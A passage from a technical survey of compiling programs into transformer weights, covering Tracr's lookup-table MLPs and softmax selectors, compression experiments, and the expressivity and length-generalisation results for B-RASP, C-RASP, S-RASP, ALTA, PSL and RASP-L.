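| `tokens:x` | embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `tokens:a` | embedding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `tokens:c` | embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `tokens:b`, `tokens:pad` | embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices` (which of the five is 1) | embedding | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
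| `one` | embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | MLP of layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | attention of layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention in layer 1 and the MLP in layer 2 write nothing. The computation consists of one MLP and one head.

The MLP works as a lookup table. Its first matrix copies the dimensions for the four letters into four hidden units, so exactly one hidden unit is 1 at each letter and none is active at BOS. The second matrix holds the answer for each unit, which is 1 for x and 0 for the other letters. An MLP can compute any function of a single categorical variable this way, however irregular, because the active unit selects the stored answer.

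For a function of two variables, the MLP needs a hidden unit for every pair of values. The unit for "letter a at index 1" can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{tokens:a} + \text{indices:1} - 1)$, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. With 100 letters and 100 positions, the MLP needs 10,000 hidden units.

Numerical variables need a different kind of table. Tracr has a list of the numbers that can occur, so it divides the number line into intervals around them and assigns an output to each interval. For example, `selector_width` turns $1/(k+1)$ back into $k$. If $k$ is at most 2, the possible inputs are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The MLP can output 2 for inputs below about 0.4, 1 for inputs between about 0.4 and 0.75, and 0 for larger inputs. ReLU units produce steep ramps instead of perfect steps, but no possible input falls on a ramp. Longer inputs need more steps, which agrees with Yehudai and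 colleagues' proof that the width of such an MLP must grow with the input length. Compiled models are only approximately right on numbers, and Tracr's tests allow errors of up to 0.5 percent.

### How softmax imitates a yes-or-no selector

The head in layer 2 has to split its weight equally among the selected positions and give the others nothing. Tracr first combines the query and key matrices into one, so that the score is

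$$s_{ij} = z_i^\top W_{QK}\, z_j ,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the position that reads and the position it may read from. When both positions store their index as a one-hot vector, this multiplication looks up one entry in a table. For `prevs`, the entry is 1 if the key's index is at most the query's index and 0 otherwise. BOS has a fixed entry of 1/2. Tracr then multiplies every entry by 100.

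Without that factor, softmax would give much of the weight to positions that aren't selected. At the letter a, the first x and the a itself would score 1, the two later letters would score 0, and BOS would score 0.5. Each selected position would get only 30 percent of the weight, the later x would get 11 percent, and the head would return 0.41 instead of 0.5. With the factor, the scores are 100, 0 and 50. Each selected position then outweighs BOS by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the later letters by far more, so the head returns almost exactly 0.5.

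In Tracr's models, BOS gets a score halfway between those of selected and unselected positions, to handle rows where the selector picks nothing. If every score in such a row were 0, the weight would spread evenly, and, as Lindner and colleagues point out, "select nothing" would have the same effect as "select everything". Because BOS scores below any selected position and above every unselected one, it takes the weight only if the row is empty, and its value then serves as the default.

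Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that softmax transformers can simulate hard-attention transformers if the temperature (the number that divides the scores) suits the smallest gap between the best score and the rest. Tracr can use the same factor every time because its scores are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the gap is known beforehand. But a fixed factor does not work for unlimited lengths. *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* (2024) proves that softmax attention over a fixed vocabulary cannot stay focused on a few positions as the input keeps growing. Compiled models are far from this limit, since a million unselected positions competing against BOS would together take less than $10^{-15}$ of the weight.

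### What the compiler cannot accept

Lindner and colleagues report that they compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, after rewriting a few of them. However, their program for several bracket types, which they call Dyck-n, recognises only the easier language in which each type balances independently. It keeps a running balance for each type and checks that no balance goes below zero and that all end at zero, so it accepts the wrongly nested string "([)]".

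Rewriting is necessary because Tracr supports only part of RASP. The biggest omission is combining selectors with `and` and `or`. *Counting Like Transformers* describes RASP's freedom to do this as unrealistic, since a product of queries and keys cannot compute every RASP selector. Tracr accepts a combination if both conditions compare the same two s-ops, because one table can then hold the combined answer. It does not support combining conditions on different s-ops, because these are stored in different blocks and their contributions to the score are added together.

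Adding is a problem for `or`. If each condition that holds contributes 1, a position that meets both conditions scores 2 and gets nearly all the attention weight, leaving little for positions that meet only one, although RASP would weight them equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of weights avoids this, except in special cases such as when a condition is always true.

For `and`, adding the scores nearly works. A position that meets both conditions scores 2 and wins, as it should. If no position meets both, those that meet one score 1 and beat BOS, but raising the BOS score from 1/2 to 3/2 would prevent that. The first version of the Tracr paper included a proof that `and` was impossible in general, but the proof required the combined score to equal the product of the two original scores, a stricter condition than softmax needs. A reader pointed this out in a comment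 on Lindner and colleagues' post about Tracr on the forum LessWrong, and the person who replied agreed that support for `and` should be fairly easy to add. The later version of the paper still leaves out both operators because none of the methods Lindner and colleagues considered could be chained freely. For example, an MLP could merge two s-ops into one with a value for every pair of their values, but the number of dimensions multiplies with each merge.

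A programmer can sometimes avoid the operators. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program uses `or` to keep equal tokens in their original order. The Tracr version instead adds a small fraction of the index to each token, so 3, 2, 3 becomes 3, 2.2, 3.4 and no ties remain. With five possible tokens and five positions, this creates 25 possible values, each with its own dimension.

Tracr also requires every s-op to be either categorical or numerical, because the two kinds of variable are represented differently in the residual stream. It treats an s-op as categorical unless the programmer marks it as numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension per value, while a numerical variable has a single dimension and stores the number as its size along it. Averaging works only for numerical variables, because the average of the one-hot vectors for 2 and 4 is half a 2 and half a 4, not a 3. A head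 that copies categorical values must therefore select a single position, or several with the same value. The compiler can't always detect violations, because they can depend on the input. When one occurs, the compiled model no longer matches its program and gives wrong answers without warning, so users have to check for violations by running the program on sample inputs.

Keys and queries must be categorical. If the stream held each index as a single number, the score for a given query would rise or fall steadily as the key's number increased. The highest score would always go to the largest or smallest key, so a head could never single out index 2 among the indices 0 to 4. With one-hot vectors, the table can contain any pattern of ones and zeros.

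The BOS token is compulsory because of the empty rows, and because `selector_width` uses it to count.

Tracr's models also have no layer normalisation, which would make a stored value of 1/3 change with the other variables at that position.

Compiled models differ from language models in two further ways. By default, a compiled model has no causal mask. Tracr can add one, and `frac_prevs` would then not need to exclude later positions itself, but the usual program for computing the input's length would stop working because it has to read the whole input. RASP programs also return one definite value at each position, whereas components of language models often just make some next tokens more or less likely. Tracr cannot express such a component.

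### Squeezing 14 dimensions into 6

Giving every variable its own dimensions makes a compiled model easy to read, but trained models probably don't store information so tidily. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled models, both to make them more realistic and to study superposition in models that carry out several steps.

They used a single matrix $W$ with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, where $D$ is the original width of the stream and $d$ the smaller one. The compressed model stores a stream vector $x$, written as a row, as $xW$. Before a layer reads from the stream, $W^\top$ expands it back to $D$ numbers, so the layer receives $xWW^\top$ instead of $x$. All layers share the same $W$. The researchers froze the compiled weights and trained only $W$, using gradient descent on the loss

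$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_{\text{layers } i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2 .$$

In this formula, $x$ is the model's input, $f$ and $\hat f_W$ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and $h_i$ and $\hat h_{W,i}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in each. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards reaching them through the same intermediate results as the original model.

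Averaged over ten training runs, the six-dimensional model for `frac_prevs` did essentially as well as the original 14-dimensional one, but performance got worse below six dimensions.

The researchers knew what each original dimension meant, so they could see what $W$ did with it. For a version with eight dimensions, they computed the $D \times D$ table that shows how much of each variable survives compression and how much leaks into the others. The variables central to the computation, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept dimensions of their own. The compression discarded letters that don't affect the answer, such as `a`. The five position variables stayed but overlapped. Only one of them is ever active at a position, and the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues also packed features together under that condition. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps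 the directions along which data vary most, made different choices, because a variable can vary a lot without mattering to the task.

In a result that went beyond the toy networks, the directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` partly overlapped, although both are active at the same positions once the first MLP has run. The two variables carry the same information, so confusing them causes little error. In preliminary experiments, Lindner and colleagues changed the data so that two variables shared more or less information, and the overlaps changed too. They noted that existing accounts of superposition did not explain this. The evidence comes from very small programs and one compression method, so it gives researchers something to look for in trained models but doesn't show that they behave this way.

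### The same answers by another route

The second program they compressed, `sort_unique`, sorts numbers that are all different:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
output     = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

On 3, 5, 4, 2 the program counts the smaller tokens for each position, which gives targets of 1, 3, 2 and 0, and the second line moves each token to its target. (The Tracr paper prints `<=` in the first line, which would make every target one too large. The code in *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs for interpretability research, has `<`.)

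Lindner and colleagues tested whether the compressed model still worked the same way as the original by comparing the outputs of their layers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity had been close to 1 for `frac_prevs`, but for `sort_unique` it stayed at about 0.8 even as sorting accuracy approached 100 percent.

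They traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a categorical variable with six dimensions, one for each count from 0 to 5. The compressed model used only one of them, which suggests it had switched to a numerical encoding that represents the target position as a quantity along a single direction. The penalty on layer outputs should have discouraged the switch, but the gain in the output term outweighed it. This explanation is probably incomplete, because an attention head can't test for equality using a single number. The compressed model may be combining that number with something else in the residual stream.

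This weakens the main reason for compiling a model, which is that people know how it works. After compression, the RASP program still describes what the model computes, but may no longer describe how. Suppose a researcher tests an interpretability tool on the compressed sorter and the tool reports a numerical target position. The report would be marked wrong if the researcher checked it against the program, even though it may describe the model correctly. Measuring accuracy wouldn't expose the problem, since both encodings sort the numbers. Lindner and colleagues also concluded that a compressed model may not be faithful to its program, even when training can change only one projection.

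Comparing layer outputs helps, but a similarity of 0.8 does not show by itself whether the model has changed its algorithm or only how it stores a variable. A more direct check is to intervene on both models, for example by replacing a variable's value with its value on another input, and see whether they respond alike. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a 2024 collection of 86 programs with compiled transformers. Its makers trained the models so that interventions had the same effects as in the uncompressed versions, instead of learning a projection.

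## How do the later languages differ from RASP?

Tracr accepts only part of RASP, and several later languages have similar limits built in. A language with fewer operations is easier to prove theorems about but often harder to write in. The languages differ in how attention picks positions, which values a program can hold, what information about positions it can use and whether it can loop. Only some have a working compiler.

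### True-or-false values and hard attention

B-RASP, short for Boolean RASP, is the smallest of these languages. Every value in it is true or false. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) introduced it in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. A program starts with one true-or-false sequence for each letter of the alphabet. An attention operation finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition, and the search can be limited to earlier or later positions. The operation returns a value from that position, or a default if no position meets the condition.

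The following program, rewritten here in plainer notation, checks whether brackets balance and are nested at most two deep:

```
prev_open   = rightmost j < i:                 is j "("?   default F
next_close  = leftmost  j > i:                 is j ")"?   default F
inner       = ("(" and next_close) or (")" and prev_open)
outer_open  = rightmost j < i with not inner:  is j "("?   default F
outer_close = leftmost  j > i with not inner:  is j ")"?   default F
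ok          = inner or ("(" and outer_close) or (")" and outer_open)
accept      = any j with not ok:               F           default T
```

`inner` marks brackets whose partner is right beside them. The next two lines skip those brackets and check for partners among the rest. In "(())", the middle pair is inner and the program then matches the outer brackets, so it accepts. In "((()))", the first bracket's nearest neighbour that isn't inner is another "(", so the program rejects. Deeper nesting takes more lines, and no single B-RASP program can handle every depth.

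B-RASP has so few operations that Yang, Chiang and Angluin could prove exactly which formal languages its programs recognise. A formal language is a set of strings, and a program recognises it if it accepts those strings and no others. B-RASP programs recognise exactly the star-free languages, as do transformers with hard attention, masking and no position embeddings.

A language is star-free if it can be built from single letters using union, concatenation and complement ("every string except these"), without the star that means "repeat any number of times". The language (ab)\*, which contains ab, abab and so on, is star-free even though it is written with a star, because it can also be described as all strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and don't contain aa or bb. The language (aa)\*, which contains the even-length strings of a's, is not star-free. A star-free description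 can specify the order of letters but not whether a count is odd or even.

The proof uses linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order in which things occur. Logicians already knew that this logic defines exactly the star-free languages. In it, "p since q" is true at a position if q was true at some earlier position and p has been true everywhere in between. B-RASP can compute this with one attention operation, which selects the rightmost earlier position where q is true or p is false and returns the value of q there.

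The proof must also show how to turn any hard-attention transformer into a program. This is possible because each head reads at most one position. With an alphabet of four letters, a position can start with one of four vectors. After a layer with one head, its vector depends only on its old vector and on the one it read, if any, so there are at most 4 × 5 = 20 possibilities. The next layer allows at most 420 and the third 176,820. These limits do not grow with the length of the input, so a fixed set of true-or-false variables can record which vector a position holds. The argument fails for softmax attention because it can produce the averages 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end.

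The theorem therefore guarantees that a program exists, but not that anyone could read it. It is more useful for applying results from logic to transformers. One such result is that, for any number of layers, adding one more lets hard-attention transformers recognise a language they could not recognise before.

The main drawback of hard attention is that it is less realistic. It cannot average over the input, so B-RASP can't check whether a string has more a's than b's. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers learn this majority task and solve it on longer inputs than they saw in training. Yang, Chiang and Angluin defended hard attention as a stepping stone. They pointed out that real attention heads often focus on very few positions, and that hard attention cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd),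 which softmax transformers can compute in principle but fail to learn in practice.

Researchers have also used B-RASP to write down a transformer's design. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) gives a B-RASP program for a transformer that models STRIPS, a classical formalism for planning problems.

### Counts and soft attention

C-RASP has no operation for picking out a position. Its programs can only count. *Counting Like Transformers* introduced it as the first version of RASP that provably compiles into causally masked softmax transformers with no limit on input length. These are all its operations:

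| Result | Operation | Value at position $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Letter test | whether the letter at $i$ is, say, a |
| | Not, and | the usual logical combinations |
| | Comparison | whether $C_1(i) \le C_2(i)$ |
| | Constant | true |
| Integer | Counting | $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$, the number of positions up to $i$ where $P$ is true |
| | Conditional | $C_1(i)$ if $P(i)$ is true, otherwise $C_2(i)$ |
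| | Addition, subtraction | $C_1(i) + C_2(i)$, $C_1(i) - C_2(i)$ |
| | Minimum, maximum | the smaller or larger of $C_1(i)$ and $C_2(i)$ |
| | Constant | 1 |

Counting is the only operation that moves information between positions. The program for Dyck-1, brackets of one type nested to any depth, has seven lines. The table shows the program's run on two strings that it should reject.

| Line | "(()" | "())(" |
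|---|---|---|
| `opens` = count of "(" | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| `closes` = count of ")" | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| `bad` = `opens` < `closes` | F, F, F | F, F, T, F |
| `bads` = count of `bad` | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| `matched` = (`bads` = 0) | T, T, T | T, T, F, F |
| `balanced` = (`opens` = `closes`) | F, F, F | F, T, F, T |
| `accept` = `matched` and `balanced` | F, F, F | F, T, F, F |

The value of `accept` at the last position is the answer. The first string fails because one bracket remains open. The second has as many closing brackets as opening ones, but its third bracket closes one that was never opened, which `bads` records. The T at the second position is correct because "()" is balanced.

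To compile a count, the construction sets the query and key matrices to zero. Every score is then 0, so softmax gives equal weight to BOS and the $i$ positions so far. If the head's values are 1 where $P$ is true and 0 elsewhere, the head returns $C(i)/(i+1)$. At the third bracket of "())(", this is 1/4 for `opens` and 2/4 for `closes`.

Tracr's `selector_width` has to turn such a fraction back into a whole number, which requires a wider MLP for longer inputs. C-RASP avoids this step by comparing two fractions directly. They have the same denominator, so the result is the same as comparing the counts.

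The remaining difficulty is that the fractions get closer together as the input grows. The construction handles this with layer normalisation, which Tracr leaves out. To test whether `closes` ≤ `opens`, the MLP computes (`opens` − `closes` + 0.5) / $(i+1)$. Counts are whole numbers, so the numerator is at least 0.5 if the comparison is true and at most −0.5 if it is false. The MLP then limits the quotient to $\pm 0.5/(i+1)$, which gives −0.125 at the third bracket. It does the same to every other entry in the residual stream, so all entries have the same size, and layer normalisation rescales them to 1 or −1. This still works at position 1,000, where the entries are only about 0.0005 in size before rescaling.

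This rescaling destroys the counts but preserves the true-or-false values, so the construction uses each count before the rescaling overwrites it. The number of layers is at most the nesting depth of the counts. The bracket program needs two layers because `bads` counts the positions where a comparison of counts is true.

The guarantee for any length assumes exact arithmetic, because a computer with fixed precision would eventually round $1/(i+1)$ to zero. However, theorists have since shown that C-RASP exactly matches one formal model of fixed-precision transformers. A C-RASP program of depth $k$ can define a language if and only if such a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise it, as Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*. They note that the compiled model needs about two dimensions per variable, because the construction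 stores every value with its negative to keep the mean at zero. They count nine variables in the bracket program, so it needs 18 dimensions plus a constant.

C-RASP and B-RASP each express languages that the other cannot. C-RASP can recognise Dyck-1 at any depth, and strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. But it does not seem able to check whether a string contains two a's in a row, which is easy in B-RASP. The 2024 paper did not determine C-RASP's exact limits. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) settled this for the regular languages, the ones a finite automaton can recognise, in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. Their algorithm decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, an algebraic counterpart of its automaton.

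C-RASP has no operation for retrieval, in which a head's query determines what it reads. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP needs programs of exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax transformers solve efficiently. They also trained small transformers on k-hop induction, which chains several lookups like those of an induction head. Going by C-RASP, this task should be hard, but the models solved it even on inputs longer than those in training. A C-RASP program for a task is good evidence that a softmax transformer can do it, but the lack of a short program is weak evidence that it can't.

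A small language also makes programs easier to check automatically. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translated C-RASP into Lustre, a language for processing streams of data. This let them use existing model checkers, which verify properties of a program automatically. They also built a search procedure that finds C-RASP programs from examples, and used it to shorten known programs and complete partly specified ones.

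### Positions and outputs of a different length

RASP programs can do any arithmetic on position numbers. B-RASP and C-RASP have no position numbers, so their only information about order comes from the mask, which separates earlier from later positions.

Details of the mask therefore affect which languages a transformer can recognise. B-RASP uses a strict mask, which stops a position from reading from itself, while standard transformers allow this. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that without strict masks, hard-attention transformers cannot distinguish a letter from the same letter repeated. They cannot recognise (ab)\*, for example, because it contains ab but not aab. Adding position embeddings made of sine waves with rational frequencies lets hard-attention transformers recognise more languages, such as (aa)\*, because a wave that repeats every two positions marks which positions are even.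 They still cannot recognise parity, which depends on the number of 1s rather than their positions.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends C-RASP with counts restricted to positions that stand in a given relation to the current one. With the relation "immediately before", such a count would show whether the previous letter was an a, which plain C-RASP seems unable to do. The corresponding transformer adds a bonus to the attention scores of related positions and multiplies all scores by the logarithm of the input length, so attention can stay focused as the input grows. Other designers have restricted arithmetic on positions for a different reason, as in RASP-L, a dialect meant to predict what transformers learn.

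In *Transformers as Transducers*, Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024) needed positions to study functions that turn one string into another, possibly of a different length. They developed their language, S-RASP, in steps, starting from a version of B-RASP that outputs letters. That version can add 1 to a binary number by flipping each digit that has no 0 to its right, so 01011 becomes 01100.

They then introduced position numbers, along with addition, subtraction and attention to a computed position. This is enough to reverse each block between markers, turning |ab|cde| into |ba|edc|. Each position adds the positions of the markers on either side of it, subtracts its own, and reads from the resulting position. Counting from 0, the c is at position 4 between markers at 3 and 7, so it reads from position 3 + 7 − 4 = 6, which holds the e.

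S-RASP adds one more operation, the prefix sum, which gives each position the sum of the integers at all positions up to and including it. A program can use it to work out where each piece of output starts. Suppose A should become aa, B should disappear and C should become ccd. On ABBC, the pieces have lengths 2, 0, 0 and 3. Their running totals are 2, 2, 2 and 5, and subtracting each piece's own length gives starting positions of 0, 2, 2 and 2. The ccd therefore starts at position 2, and the output is aaccd. Padding symbols at the end of the input make room for longer outputs.

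Theorists classify string functions by the kind of machine that can compute them. The machines for the classes relevant here cannot count modulo a fixed number, the same restriction as for star-free languages.

- B-RASP computes exactly the functions in the smallest class, the aperiodic rational functions.
- B-RASP with positions covers a larger class, whose machines can move back and forth over the input.
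- S-RASP covers a still larger class, whose machines can also leave markers on the input. One such function writes out a string as many times as it has letters.

The two larger languages can also compute functions outside these classes, such as copying the first half of a string, so the classes don't describe their full power. Strobl and colleagues proved that transformers with average-hard attention can run every S-RASP program, but did not prove the same for softmax attention. S-RASP programs are easier to write than B-RASP ones because they can use numbers, but S-RASP lacks B-RASP's exact characterisation and C-RASP's guarantee for softmax.

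### Loops and sparse rules

None of the languages described so far has loops, but a transformer can loop if all its layers have the same weights, since each layer then repeats the same computation. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) at Google used this idea in *ALTA*, a language with an interpreter and a compiler. The compiler can also produce Universal Transformers, which repeat a layer until the computation is finished.

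An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and a function that updates the variables at each position. In ALTA's parity program, every position has a `parity` bit, which starts as the input bit, and a `done` flag, which starts as true only at the first position. In each round, every position that isn't done reads its left neighbour's variables. If the neighbour is done, the position's `parity` bit becomes 0 if the two parity bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and its `done` flag becomes true.

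| Input 1, 0, 1 | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last bit is 0 because the input has an even number of 1s. An input of length $N$ takes $N-1$ layers.

Tracr's MLP needs a hidden unit for every combination of values. ALTA's compiler instead turns the update function into rules such as "if `done` is 0, the left neighbour is done, its parity is 1 and this position's parity is 0, set `parity` to 1". Each rule takes one hidden unit, and a variable keeps its value if no rule applies. Checking whether five letters spell one of 1,000 known words takes 1,000 rules in ALTA, while a full table needs $26^5$ entries, almost 12 million.

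Shaw and colleagues tested this on SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into action sequences such as JUMP JUMP. Their program parses the command into a tree and reads the actions off it. Its variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP. The model got every example in the dataset right, using up to 512 layers on the longest ones. Another program adds two whole numbers in $N+2$ layers, where $N$ is the number of digits in the longer one. The compiled model made no errors on a sample of numbers with 1 to 50 digits.

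These results show that transformers can represent the algorithms, but not that they would learn them in training. To study the difference, Shaw and colleagues trained models on program traces. They ran a program on the training inputs, recorded all variables before and after each step, and trained the MLP to reproduce each step. The compiler supplied the attention weights, so the models had far more help than in ordinary training.

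They compared three parity programs, training on inputs of up to 20 bits and testing on 21 to 40 bits:

- The looping program with absolute position numbers failed on longer inputs, because training never covers the embeddings of later positions.
- A one-layer program that counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd worked on longer inputs only if they had no more 1s than the training inputs. The MLP had never seen larger totals.
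- The looping program with relative positions worked at every length tested. Short inputs already use all of its rules.

Shaw and colleagues could predict this pattern without training a model. They removed every rule and condition that made no difference on the training inputs, then tested the remaining program on longer inputs. They also proved that if a rule or condition can be removed this way, the training data leave some of the compiled MLP's weights undetermined. In the parity experiments, the reduced programs failed in the same places as the trained models.

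In ordinary training, on inputs and answers alone, every variant behaved like the one-layer counting program. That program has 31 rules, while the stripped-down looping program with relative positions has only 7. The models' behaviour therefore fitted the program that needs the fewest layers, rather than the one with the fewest rules. Models trained in the ordinary way on SCAN also generalised poorly, even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers, although the stripped-down ALTA program solved the hardest test sets.

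A different training objective might favour the simpler solution. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied objectives that measure how many bits it takes to describe a model together with the data it has to explain. They used ALTA's compiler to build a transformer that emulates a Turing machine, with the machine's program stored in the embeddings of extra input tokens. They used this construction to prove that, as models grow, some objectives of this kind compress data as well as any other method, up to a constant. In an experiment on an algorithmic task, their objective favoured a simple hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such a solution.

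ALTA programs are compact and can express algorithms that RASP can't, but they compile to unusual transformers that share weights across layers and have no layer normalisation. Like Tracr, ALTA has limited support for numerical computation and can't represent a probability distribution over outputs.

### Rules without attention

In all these languages, the programmer writes attention operations or specifies attention heads, whereas the Production System Language (PSL) hides them from the programmer. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed PSL in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* to explain how a transformer could pick up a pattern from its prompt and apply it to new material.

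For example, a prompt pairs "x = y" with the answer "y or not x", then gives "(u and v) = z" without an answer. The right continuation is "z or not (u and v)". Because "(u and v)" is longer than "x", the model can't copy from the same positions as in the example and has to work out which stretches of text fill which slots. Smolensky and colleagues also used random strings of symbols, so knowledge of English or logic wouldn't help.

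A PSL program is a list of production rules, an idea from classical AI. Each rule has a condition, which requires certain variables to have certain values, and an action, which writes values into variables. The rules run in order, and the sequence can repeat. One set of rules parses the prompt into slots and another generates the answer.

The compiler first translates these rules into a lower-level language of symbolic queries, keys and values, and then into the weights of a transformer that has only attention layers and uses discrete attention. Smolensky and colleagues proved that the framework is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough steps and memory.

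For this kind of task, a rule about slots is easier to follow than a chain of selectors. But the rules describe the network's operations less directly, and the network is a modified transformer. Smolensky and colleagues said they had shown how a network *could* do such tasks, not how trained language models do them, and offered the mechanism as a source of hypotheses to test on those models.

### Proofs of compilation and working compilers

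"Compiles" can mean two things. For B-RASP, C-RASP and S-RASP, it means that someone has proved that suitable weights exist and described how to construct them. For ALTA and PSL, it means that software produces the weights. The table also includes D-RASP, which Huang and colleagues designed for translating transformers into programs.

| Language | Attention | Values | Positions | Loops | Link to weights |
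|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | average-hard, any comparison | any | free arithmetic | no | Tracr compiles part of it |
| B-RASP | hard, one position | true or false | mask only | no | proofs in both directions |
| C-RASP | softmax with equal weights | true or false, integers | mask only | no | proofs in both directions, the second for fixed precision |
| S-RASP | average-hard | letters, true or false, integers | addition and subtraction | no | proof from program to weights |
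| ALTA | softmax imitating yes-or-no selectors | categories, numbers, sets | absolute or relative | yes | working compiler |
| PSL | discrete | symbols | variables only | yes | working compiler |
| D-RASP | softmax with arbitrary matrices | vectors of real numbers | one-hot vectors | no | decompiled from trained models |

The languages closest to standard transformers do not have working compilers. C-RASP programs can be translated into transformers with ordinary softmax attention and layer normalisation, but *Counting Like Transformers* presented the translation as a proof and left its implementation to others.

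## Do short programs predict what transformers learn?

A C-RASP program for a task proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does through length generalization, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. A model trained on strings of up to 50 letters should still work at 100 if it has learned a general algorithm, but will fail if it relies on a trick that only works for the shorter strings.

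Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, began with a counting task. Given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A transformer trained on runs of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on runs of 100. A simple method works at any length: find the two numbers in the prompt, compare the latest output with the second one, and either stop or add 1. The researchers suspected that transformers learn the general method when it is simple for a transformer to carry out. To test this, they needed a language in which program length measures that kind of simplicity.

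### RASP-L

RASP is too permissive for the purpose, because it includes operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined RASP-L ("learnable RASP"), which restricts RASP in three ways:

- Every position reads only from itself and earlier positions, as in a language model. The value at the last position is the next token.
- All values are 8-bit integers. RASP allows any function on real numbers at a single position, however intricate.
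- A program may compare two position numbers or move to the next or previous one, but may not do any other arithmetic with them.

The last restriction matters most. RASP can halve a position number, for example, but position embeddings that support halving on inputs of length 20 may not support it at length 50, so a program that halves positions may need different weights for each length. RASP-L also adds one feature to RASP, letting attention return the minimum or maximum of the selected values as well as their average.

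Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, the task must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture rests on a simple model of learning, in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Zhou and colleagues meant the conjecture to predict behaviour and left open whether the trained weights contain anything like the program.

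The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks, four of which have short RASP-L programs. They counted an output as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Example | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | yes | near perfect at twice the training length |
| Most frequent letter | a b b c b a c b > b | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training up to length 10 |
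| Copy, letters all different | a c d b > a c d b | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy, two letters only | a a b a > a a b a | no | fails |
| Addition | 54 + 37 > 91 | no | chance level at 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 0 > even | no | chance level at 5 extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show the effect of the restriction on positions. An induction head can copy a string if every letter is different, because the last letter written has only one match in the prompt. If the string uses only two different letters, the model has to keep track of its place in the string, which takes arithmetic on positions.

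Variety in the training data mattered too. On the counting task, models trained on runs of a single length did not generalise at all.

### Rewriting addition and parity

The conjecture may have been fitted to known successes and failures, so Zhou and colleagues also used it to change the outcome for addition. Addition is hard in RASP-L because the program has to line up digits by position, and the carry runs from right to left while the model writes from left to right. They added index hints, putting the same letter before digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 and the model could find the digits it needed by their letter. They also had the model write the answer backwards, as b1a9, so that each carry depended only on digits already written.

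With hints, both digit orders generalised on random sums, which rarely need long carries. On sums such as 381 + 619, where the carry passes through every digit, only the reversed order generalised. Most reversed-order runs trained on more than 40 digits were perfect at 50. Forward addition with hints also has a RASP-L program, but a much longer one. Models began to generalise in the forward order once the training data included many long carries.

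For parity, the model could write intermediate results in a scratchpad. It listed each 1 in the input by its index hint and recorded after each one whether the count so far was odd or even, so every step needed only the previous result. All models trained on inputs of length up to 40 were perfectly accurate at length 50.

The result for a scratchpad that finds the most frequent letter was more telling, because the conjecture went against intuition. The scratchpad looks natural to a person, but no short RASP-L program can produce it. Models trained with it learned more slowly and were less accurate on longer inputs than models that answered directly.

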